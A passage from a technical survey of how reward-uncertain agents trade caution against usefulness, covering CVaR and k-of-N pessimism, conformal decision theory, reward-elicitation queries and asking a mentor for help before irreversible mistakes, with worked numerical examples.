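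The second problem is closer to Lavaland. The agent sees one demonstration that crosses only white cells on its way to an exit, and must then plan from a corner where the shortest way out crosses red cells. It doesn't know how bad red is. Brown and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95 and compared two versions of $\psi$:

- When $\psi$ was the plan's advantage over the demonstrator, the agent with $\lambda = 0$ avoided red completely, and agents with a higher $\lambda$ were more willing to cut across it.
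- When $\psi$ was simply the plan's return, the agent crossed one red cell even at $\lambda = 0$. White cells might also be costly, and a long detour crosses many of them.

The reference point matters with CVaR, as it does with maximin. Brown and colleagues also ran a maximin method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, which always avoided red. Its strong emphasis on matching the demonstrator's feature totals made its actions highly random, and it didn't always reach the exit quickly. BROIL's advantage-based version had better average and tail returns than both this method and a risk-neutral one. However, they measured those returns across the posterior, which BROIL optimises, and not against a true reward function.

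*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* extends the method to continuous states and actions with unknown dynamics. At each update, the agent tries out its current policy and scores the same trajectories under all $N$ reward hypotheses. It then finds the threshold $\sigma^*$ and adjusts the policy using

$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(r_i)\, \mathbf{1}\left[v(\pi_\theta, r_i) \le \sigma^*\right] \nabla_\theta v(\pi_\theta, r_i)$$

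where $\theta$ is the list of the policy's parameters, $v(\pi_\theta, r_i)$ is its return under hypothesis $r_i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for hypotheses at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Only the hypotheses under which the current policy does badly affect this part of the update, and they change as the policy improves. Scoring each trajectory $N$ times takes more computation but no extra experience in the environment. The method outperformed other imitation learning algorithms when the demonstrations were few and ambiguous.

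### Averaging the worst few samples

Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a related rule, $k$-of-$N$, to train agents to be cautious. Their algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ reward functions from the agent's beliefs, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on those. The agent maximises the average when $k = N$, and approaches optimising for the worst case when $k = 1$ and $N$ is large. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the objective approaches CVaR over the worst $k/N$ of the posterior.

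A 1-of-20 agent would take the shortcut. A draw of 20 includes the −30 hypothesis 18% of the time, so the shortcut scores $46 - 60 \times 0.18$, or about 35, close to the 34 that CVaR gives for the worst 5%. With $k$ fixed at 1, the agent takes the shortcut for $N$ up to 91 and refuses it for larger $N$. Because the algorithm keeps drawing new samples, its choice doesn't depend on whether one particular sample includes the bad hypothesis, unlike the choice of a planner that samples once.

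A setting of 1-of-20 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of caution, because the result also depends on whether the agent plans for each image separately or for many at once. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the most pessimistic agent, which used 1-of-20, asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of images of letters when it planned for each image separately. When it planned for all the clothing images at once, it asked for help on only 29% of them. The $k$ worst reward functions then had to be bad on average across the whole collection, and a function that is bad for one image may be good for another.

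Asking for help was an obvious fallback in that task because the reward for it never varied. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then removed that option. In the new task, naming digit $a$ earned $a + 1$ if correct and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. Guessing 9 therefore earned 10 or lost about 1.2, while guessing 0 earned 1 or lost about 0.2. A blind guess averaged −0.1 whichever digit was chosen. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic agents chose lower digits, for which a wrong answer lost less.

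A third task restored the help action but made it unreliable. Asking for help earned 0.05 when a signal in the image showed that help was available, and otherwise lost about 1.2, as much as the worst possible mistake. On clothing images, the pessimistic agents asked for help much more than the others when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and went back to choosing low digits. This is encouraging for the problem of unsafe fallbacks, because the agents used ordinary rewards to learn when the fallback was safe. But they had seen both values of the signal in training, whereas a car on a new kind of road may have no such experience of stopping there.

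The method is limited in practice because its algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state, evaluates each policy exactly, and assumes that the agent knows the effects of its actions.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the rule to an agent that sees its reward only some of the time, which is closer to the situation of an agent facing a novel feature. A robot watered plants in a room. Its reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. A robot with a single learned reward model watered ordinary plants well in both halves. When the right half also contained cacti, which the robot had never seen in the left half, it watered them about as often as the plants, although the reward for watering a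 cactus was −1.

In the final test, the left half contained plants and cacti, and the right half also contained plants of an unfamiliar type. The robot perceived each type as three numbers, each 0 or 1. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and compared two $k$-of-$N$ policies with the single-model robot. The table gives the single-model robot's average waterings per episode, and the pessimistic policies' waterings as a multiple of that number.

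| Plant type | Single model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, left half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary plants, right half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| Unfamiliar type 1,0,0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| Unfamiliar type 1,1,1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |

The pessimistic policies watered familiar plants more and the type 1,0,0 about five times less. The robot perceived a cactus as 0,1,1, the exact opposite of 1,0,0, which is probably why the single model rated that type so highly. The single-model figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Moving from 5-of-10 to 1-of-10 changed little except for the type the robot rarely watered anyway.

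Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe the reduction in watering as mitigating overgeneralisation, which would be right if the unfamiliar plants were like cacti. But if the plants needed water, the pessimistic robots let them dry out, so we can't tell useful caution from overconservatism by watering frequency alone.

### Rare harms and symmetric priors

The three methods respond differently to the probability and size of a harm. In the table below, the known route is worth 10 in every row, so an agent takes the shortcut if the shortcut's score is above 10.

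| Belief about $w$ | Mean | 95% credible set | CVaR, worst 5% | 1-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 (99%) or −30 (1%) | 45.4 | 46 | 34 | 35 |
| +30 (94%) or −30 (6%) | 42.4 | −14 | −14 | 3 |
| +30 (99%) or −3,000 (1%) | 15.7 | 46 | −560 | −506 |
| +30 (99.99%) or −10,000 (0.01%) | 45.0 | 46 | 26 | 26 |

The third row shows a serious weakness of the credible set. Once a hypothesis falls outside the set, the size of the loss it predicts makes no difference, so the agent risks a loss of nearly 3,000 that it considers 1% likely. Under CVaR and $k$-of-$N$, the agent avoids that risk. In the last row, the agent takes the shortcut under every method, and if the catastrophic hypothesis is true, it ends up 9,994 points worse off than on the known route.

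Every limit on pessimism carries this risk, because an agent that doesn't let every improbable hypothesis block it will sometimes act when one of them is true. If the 0.01% estimate is well founded, taking the shortcut is reasonable, just as people drive despite a small chance of a fatal crash. But for a novel feature, the estimate comes from an untested prior and may be far too low.

A CVaR agent may also remain paralysed. CVaR over the worst 5% is the lowest average an adversary could produce by reweighting the hypotheses, if it could multiply each one's probability by up to 20. The minimax argument behind the mixture condition still works under this limit, so the fallback, scored at zero, is optimal for the agent exactly when it is optimal for some mixture that gives no hypothesis more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its posterior probability (20 times when $\alpha = 0.95$). CVaR therefore stops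 a one-in-a-million hypothesis from causing paralysis, but hypotheses that the agent considers fairly probable can still cause it.

If Jessica Taylor's opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$, are equally probable, switching on the lamp has an average value of zero, but its CVaR is negative unless it covers the whole posterior. In the Lavaland-style example with the detour blocked, lava was worth −50, 0 or +50 with equal probability. Crossing it beats staying put only if the agent averages over more than the worst 77% of the posterior, which makes it barely pessimistic.

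The width of the prior still matters as much as before. Suppose the shortcut's novel weight is normally distributed with mean 0. With a standard deviation of 3, the agent takes the shortcut once it averages over more than about 5.8% of the posterior. With a standard deviation of 6, it must average over more than about 38%. Ordinary training data can't determine which standard deviation is right. Limiting pessimism works well when evidence has made the bad hypotheses improbable, but much less well when the agent has no evidence about them.

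### Who sets the limit?

In most of this work, the designer or user sets the limit. Brown and colleagues say it should depend on the application, so a car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. This is sensible but doesn't give a specific number. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.99 in one experiment and 0.95 in the other, and at $\lambda = 0$ these values give opposite decisions about the shortcut. They also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safety.

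Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, set the level of caution from experience instead. The agent has a control variable $\lambda_t$, unrelated to BROIL's $\lambda$, and a lower value makes its decisions more cautious. After each decision it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average loss the designer will accept and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a step without loss raises $\lambda$ by 0.005, and a step with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.095. One maximum loss therefore cancels 19 steps without loss.

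Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the average loss is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

The proof sums the updates to $\lambda$. High losses would push $\lambda$ down without limit, but once it is below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$, the losses become small enough to stop it from falling further. If $\lambda_1$ is 1 above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$, $K$ is 5 and the other values are as before, the bound is 0.20 after 100 steps and 0.065 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the observations.

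The proof assumes that the decisions are "eventually safe", meaning that whatever happens, keeping $\lambda$ at or below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps brings the average loss down to an acceptable level. So the method needs a safe fallback, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that one may not exist.

The method was tested in a simulation based on video of a crowded pedestrian area, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anyone. The controller adjusted how much weight the robot gave to keeping its distance from people.

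| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Fixed, very cautious | Never reached it | No |
| Avoids calibrated prediction regions | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes |
| Conformal controller, lowest learning rate | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three higher rates | 16.2–17.4 s | No |

The very cautious planner got stuck far from the crowd, which is paralysis in a realistic setting. The planner in the third row enlarged the region where it expected each pedestrian to be whenever its predictions were wrong, even about people far from its path. This sometimes left it with no route, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. The conformal controller avoided both problems at the higher learning rates, but these results come from one scene with a fixed start and goal.

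Its main requirement is feedback. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) explains that the agent must be able to observe the true outcome after a delay, and the designer must supply a loss function that judges the decision by that outcome. A robot can measure how close it came to a pedestrian, but an agent that crosses a novel terrain can't measure how much its designer minded, so unless someone tells it, it has no loss to update $\lambda$ with.

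A bound on average loss also allows rare disasters. If a robot destroys itself once in 1,000 steps and otherwise does no harm, its average loss is 0.001, which is within a limit of 0.05. Adjusting $\lambda$ after the robot is destroyed would be too late. The method suits frequent, recoverable losses better, including near misses that warn of something worse.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets the level of caution in advance from $n$ past cases. It picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on those cases is at most $\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)/n$, which keeps the expected loss on the next case within $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, no setting qualifies until $n$ reaches 999, even with zero loss on every past case. The guarantee requires the next case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information, so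 it doesn't cover a first trip over lava after a thousand trips over grass and dirt.

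## Can asking people questions restore useful action?

A person who can see the unfamiliar cell may be able to tell the agent whether to cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking people would let the agent distinguish gold from lava. However, a strict worst-case agent often has no reason to give up reward for an answer.

### The worst-case value of a question

In the shortcut example, the known route is worth 10, and the shortcut is worth 46 if the novel cell is good and −14 if it is bad. Suppose the agent can ask someone whether the cell is good, the answer is always right, and asking reduces the agent's reward by $c$. If the cell is good, the agent takes the shortcut and ends up with $46 - c$. If the cell is bad, it takes the known route and ends up with $10 - c$. Asking therefore guarantees only $10 - c$, while taking the known route without asking guarantees 10. A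 maximin agent won't ask if $c$ is positive, however small, because under the worst hypothesis it learns that the cell is bad and takes the known route anyway.

Less extreme criteria do put a price on the answer. The table uses the original probabilities, 99% for good and 1% for bad.

| Criterion | Choice without asking | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Known route | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1.5% | Known route | 12 |
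| CVaR, worst 5% | Shortcut | 4.8 |
| Mean | Shortcut | 0.24 |
| Minimax regret | Shortcut | 24 |

Under minimax regret, asking leaves the agent $c$ short of the best plan whichever hypothesis is true. The known route can fall 36 short, so asking beats it if $c$ is below 36. But the shortcut can fall only 24 short, so an agent that can take it without asking will ask only if $c$ is at most 24. (If the agent can also choose between the routes with a weighted coin, the limit drops to 14.4.) The agent that maximises the mean will ask only if $c$ is very small, because it is already almost sure of the answer. The agent that averages over the worst 1.5% refuses the shortcut when it can't ask, but it will ask if $c$ is at most 12.

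Maximin doesn't always make information worthless. If $V_w(\pi)$ is the value of plan $\pi$ under hypothesis $w$, a free and perfectly reliable answer raises the guaranteed value exactly when

$$\min_w \max_\pi V_w(\pi) \;>\; \max_\pi \min_w V_w(\pi)$$

On the left side, the agent learns $w$ before it picks a plan, while on the right it has to pick first. The two sides are equal if, under some hypothesis, the best available plan is worth no more than the agent can guarantee without knowing $w$. In the shortcut example, the hypothesis that the cell is bad meets this condition, because no plan is then worth more than the known route's 10.

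Whether asking a question can end paralysis depends on what caused it. Suppose a lamp is at half brightness, and the agent doesn't know whether people want it one unit brighter or one unit dimmer. The agent can guarantee a reward of 0 by leaving the lamp alone, or 1 by getting a reliable answer and acting on it, so a worst-case agent would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to ask. If the lamp is already off, the agent can do no better than leave it alone if people want it dimmer. An answer then wouldn't raise the reward the agent can guarantee, so it is worth nothing to the agent.

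Jessica Taylor gives an example where even an unreliable observation helps. There are two utility functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under $v_1$ and 0 under $v_2$, the second is worth 0 under $v_1$ and 5 under $v_2$, and the third is a compromise worth 3 under both. Without further information, a worst-case agent picks the compromise. Suppose the agent first sees a signal that points to the correct function 75% of the time. If the agent follows the signal, its expected value is $0.75 \times 5 = 3.75$ under either function, which is better than 3. Following the signal is better than the compromise as long as the signal is right more than 60% of the time.

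Taylor's agent needs only the probability of each signal under each utility function, not a prior over the functions. But as with the coin toss, it has to commit to its policy before it sees the signal. If it applied maximin again afterwards, it would go back to the compromise and make no use of the information.

Taylor also found a conflict with her requirement that the designers program in everything they know. If, given that knowledge, an observation is equally likely whichever utility function is correct, the agent can't learn from it. The more the designers program in, the less the agent may learn from later answers, and Taylor saw no clear way to avoid this while keeping the guarantee.

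A designer can avoid these problems by using a separate rule, instead of maximin, to decide when the agent should ask, as Cohen and Hutter did with their mentor. The methods below do the same.

### Asking where regret is high

Computer scientists chose reward questions this way before inverse reward design existed. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that knows only upper and lower limits on the reward for each action in each state. The agent asks whether a reward is at least $b$, where $b$ is halfway between its limits, so either answer halves the interval. A person who can't put a number on a reward can instead compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble.

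To decide which reward to ask about, the agent first finds its minimax-regret policy and the alternative policy that would make it regret that choice most. If $f$ and $g$ list how often these two policies take each action in each state, and $\Delta$ is the width of each interval, the agent asks about the pair $(s,a)$ with the highest

$$\max\{f(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),\; g(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\}$$

A very uncertain reward therefore gets no questions if neither policy would ever collect it.

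Suppose the novel weight $w$ could be anywhere from −30 to +30. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut, so the agent asks whether $w$ is at least 0. If it is, the shortcut is worth at least 16 and the agent can stop asking. If not, the agent asks whether $w$ is at least −15. If the answer is no again, the shortcut is worth at most 1, so the known route is better.

Regan and Boutilier also tested a version that uses the maximin policy's visits in place of $f$ and $g$. In the shortcut example, that policy keeps to the known route and never visits the novel cell, so the agent never asks about the cell and stays ignorant of it.

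Their experiments suggest that this is a real handicap. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret-based method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. Except in the first few rounds, its policies had better worst-case values than those of the maximin methods, even though the maximin methods were optimising worst-case value. The regret-based method also left most of the uncertainty unresolved, with the total width of the intervals still at 67.8% of its initial value. A method that always asked about the widest interval cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

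In a larger test, an agent divided computing resources between two servers. The regret-based method asked questions about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs and brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions, while the maximin version asked questions about 68% of the pairs. In both tests the simulated user answered every question correctly, which inflates the results of all the methods equally.

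### Asking designers to compare rewards

In inverse reward design, the agent learns from one proxy reward function, chosen from a large set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead shows the designer a series of small sets and asks her to choose the best reward function in each. In the paper's example, Alice's flight-booking agent has learned to pick a nonstop flight for 7 dollars, but she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The agent offers her two reward functions, one that would select an overnight flight for 6 dollars and one that would select a daytime flight for 8. Neither is her favourite, but the agent learns from her choice of the second that she dislikes flying overnight. It could not have learned this from her original proxy, which identified only the best flight.

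The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second removes any unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true reward $r$, so the agent doesn't ask questions Alice would answer more or less at random.

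Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which Alice sets the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed. She could use sliders and watch the behaviour change, which may be easier than comparing two reward functions that differ in twenty ways.

They tested the method on flight shopping with 100 flights and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, even small, randomly chosen sets of reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than repeated use of ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. A procedure that built each question one reward function at a time took little computation and did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions.

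In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the agent considered only linear rewards. It became confident and still behaved badly in the test environments. Asking questions reduces an agent's uncertainty among the hypotheses it has, so if the intended reward is not one of them, the agent may stop asking while it is still wrong.

Information gain also doesn't measure what is at stake. A perfect answer about the shortcut's novel cell provides only 0.08 bits, because the agent is already 99% sure. A question with two equally likely answers provides a full bit even if it affects none of the agent's plans, so an agent that chooses questions by information gain would ask that one first. Under Regan and Boutilier's rule, it would ask about the cell first.

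The bigger limitation for paralysis is that all the questions concern behaviour in the training environment, so if that environment contains no lava, the answers provide no information about lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing environments that include the missing features. They also planned with the average reward, so their results don't show how quickly questions would end a worst-case agent's paralysis.

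### Taking the questions to new environments

Liampas dealt with both points by letting the robot collect batches of environments it meets in use and ask questions about them. A risk-averse planner controls the robot in the meantime. Each question offers five reward functions, adjusted to increase the expected information gain across the whole batch. The person then says which of the five works best in each environment, so one question about ten environments requires ten answers.

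| Set-up | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | About 50 | About 50 |
| Batches of 5, five questions per batch | 6 | 30 |
| Batches of 5, one question per batch | 3 | 15 |
| Batches of 10, three questions per batch | 1 | 10 |

The agent came close to optimal performance with a single environment but never fully identified the reward. It identified the reward exactly when given batches of environments, and variety among the environments seems to have mattered more than the number of questions about each. Liampas tried to reduce the work by asking for one answer per batch, but the agent's beliefs then did not converge on any reward function.

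In the test most relevant to novelty, each of six batches introduced features that had been absent before. The robot asked two questions per batch, with five environments in each, and reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. This is encouraging but slightly odd, because the robot had finished only four of the six batches by then, so the last features had not yet appeared. One possible explanation is that the robot was choosing from a fixed collection of complete reward functions, which a designer outside a simulation does not have. Once the robot had learned the weights on the familiar features, perhaps only one reward function in the collection still matched, and it also supplied the weights on features the robot had never met.

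### Asking permission for side effects

Sometimes an agent knows its task well enough and is unsure only about which side effects people will accept. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh have worked on methods for asking which ones are permitted. Answering these questions is usually easier than comparing reward functions, because the person only has to say whether the agent may change a particular thing.

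In an invented example, a cleaning robot can finish its job by rolling up a rug, which is worth 10, or by moving some boxes, which is worth 7. It must not do either without permission, and it has time for one question. If it asks about the rug, its largest possible regret is 7, if the rug is off limits and the boxes would have been fine. If it asks about the boxes, its largest possible regret is 10, if the boxes are off limits and the rug would have been fine. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore asks about the rug. It needn't ask about a vase in another room, since neither plan would touch it.

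Maximin gives the robot no reason to ask about either. The owner might refuse permission for everything, so asking would leave the robot's guaranteed value at zero. The robot also can't ask about side effects it doesn't represent. If the boxes are holding a door open and the robot has no feature for that, the owner may say yes without realising that the door will close.

### Help before an irreversible mistake

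The query methods so far try to identify the reward. In a different line of work, the agent asks a mentor what to do and never infers a reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks. The pay-off for an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of the pay-offs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes these pay-offs and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

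For this to work, advice has to carry over between similar inputs. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the pay-off for action $y$ on input $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the agent once asked about an input 0.01 away from the current one, reusing that advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe.

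This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, on some problems it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 20,000 sections, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 95% of the sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action adds only about 1 in 80,000 to the risk on average, but over a million rounds the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 0.3%.

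The remedy is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. The agent weights the candidate policies and updates the weights through occasional random questions to the mentor. Before taking an action that a candidate proposes, the agent measures the distance from the current input to the nearest one where the mentor took that action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor instead. This check limits how bad each mistake can be, while the learning limits how many the agent makes.

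Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to environments where actions change the future and some changes are permanent. With $n$-dimensional inputs, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The risk falls as $T$ grows because an agent that expects to run longer uses a stricter threshold. The number of questions grows no faster than roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. They also prove that the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor is at most $T+1$ times a bound like the one on risk, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

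This result suits an agent with an uncertain reward better than most results do, because the algorithm never uses the rewards. The same behaviour therefore meets the bound for every reward function that satisfies the assumptions. This worst-case guarantee over rewards doesn't paralyse the agent, which can cross the novel cell if the mentor does. But if the mentor always keeps to the known route, the agent learns that overconservatism too, because the bound compares the agent with the mentor and not with the best possible policy.

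The bounds are weak when inputs have many dimensions. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agent may have to ask, leaving out constants.

| Dimensions | Share of a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of past demonstrations would help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

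### Wrong answers, tired people and unanswerable questions

People make mistakes, and an agent's decision rule determines whether it can use an imperfect answer. Suppose the person who reports on the shortcut's novel cell is wrong 5% of the time. If the person says the cell is bad, the probability that it is bad rises from 1% to about 16%. The shortcut is still worth about 36 on average, so an agent that maximises the mean ignores the warning and crosses. It would heed the warning only if the person were wrong less than about 0.7% of the time.

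An agent that takes the minimum over every hypothesis has the opposite problem. A reassurance lowers the probability that the cell is bad to about 0.05%, but not to zero, so the agent still refuses. With a credible set that covers 99.5% of the posterior, the agent can use both answers, because the bad hypothesis stays in the set after a warning and drops out after a reassurance. Questions and limited pessimism therefore work better together than either does alone.

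Consistent errors do more damage than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests this with simulated learners that study data from an expert who is right only some of the time. An expert whose errors were random was, at worst, no help. An adversarial expert who was rarely right left the learners worse off than having no expert, because the data convinced them that they were in a different world. A well-meaning person with a firm misconception about lava could have the same effect.

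An agent may be able to correct for errors in people's answers if the errors follow a pattern. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a bound for an agent that learns which experts are worth asking while it is still learning how to correct their answers. The bound includes losses from badly chosen questions and from errors the agent makes before its corrections are accurate. But it assumes that one fixed rule relates each expert's best correction to the context. If people answer less carefully as they tire, the rule would have to include an indicator of their tiredness.

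How much fatigue matters in practice is unknown, because computers gave the answers in the experiments by Regan and Boutilier, Mindermann and colleagues, and Liampas. Those experiments measured how many answers an agent needs, but not how good a person's hundredth answer would be. Mindermann and colleagues also told the agent exactly how reliable the simulated person was. In the shortcut example, if the person's error rate rose from 0.5% to 1% with tiredness, that would be enough to make the agent that maximises the mean start ignoring warnings.

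Some questions are too hard even for an attentive person. Liampas points out that real people don't know their own reward function and would struggle to judge one from a list of weights. He suggests showing them the routes each function would produce and highlighting where the routes differ. This helps when people can recognise a bad outcome on sight, but not when the outcome is as new to them as to the agent.

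An honest "I'm not sure" can then be dangerous. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating that answer as indifference, which places the true reward very close to the number in the question. This is sensible if the person has compared two familiar options and found them equal. But if the agent asks whether the novel weight is at least 0 and the person has no idea, the same rule sets $w$ to about 0. The shortcut then appears to be worth 16, so the agent takes it even though the answer contained no information. An agent that faces novel features needs to accept "I don't know" as a separate answer that leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

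The agent also has to notice when to ask. Plaut and colleagues' method relies on exact distances between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and they describe such detection as a major open problem. If a robot's sensors make lava look like the target, the measured distance is small and the robot drives on without asking. If a detector catches 95% of dangerous unfamiliar situations and its misses are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one of 100 such situations.

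### While the agent waits

Plaut and colleagues' agent sees the mentor's action before it has to choose its own, so their bounds don't account for delay. A real person may take a minute or a day to reply, and waiting can itself do harm, as when a car stops in moving traffic.

An agent loses the least reward by asking early and carrying on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the known route and the shortcut share their first ten cells, the robot can send its question from the start and keep driving. If the answer arrives before the fork, the robot loses nothing by asking. It is still guaranteed 10, the same as if it never asked, and gets 36 more if the cell is good. Maximin ranks asking and not asking equally, but an agent that breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest values will ask. Asking early therefore removes much of the difficulty that made a worst-case agent refuse to ask.

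If no answer has arrived by the time the robot reaches the fork, it needs a default that its designers chose in advance, such as taking the known route. The robot shouldn't treat silence as permission, since silence isn't evidence about the cell. For the car, the default might be to slow down, which also gives the person more time to reply.

When help may be absent for a long time, the agent can restrict itself to situations close to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that does this without a mentor. It acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar case, where no single mistake can do too much harm, and stops acting wherever its experience shows that acting does harm. If all inputs come from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The algorithm needs to observe the reward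 after it acts. An agent that uses inverse reward design can't do this, so it could stay within a trusted region but couldn't learn from what happened there.

Liampas's robot has to wait in this way because it collects a whole batch of environments before anyone answers a question about them. Larger batches reduced the number of answers it needed, but they take longer to fill, and the robot keeps passing up good routes until the answers come.
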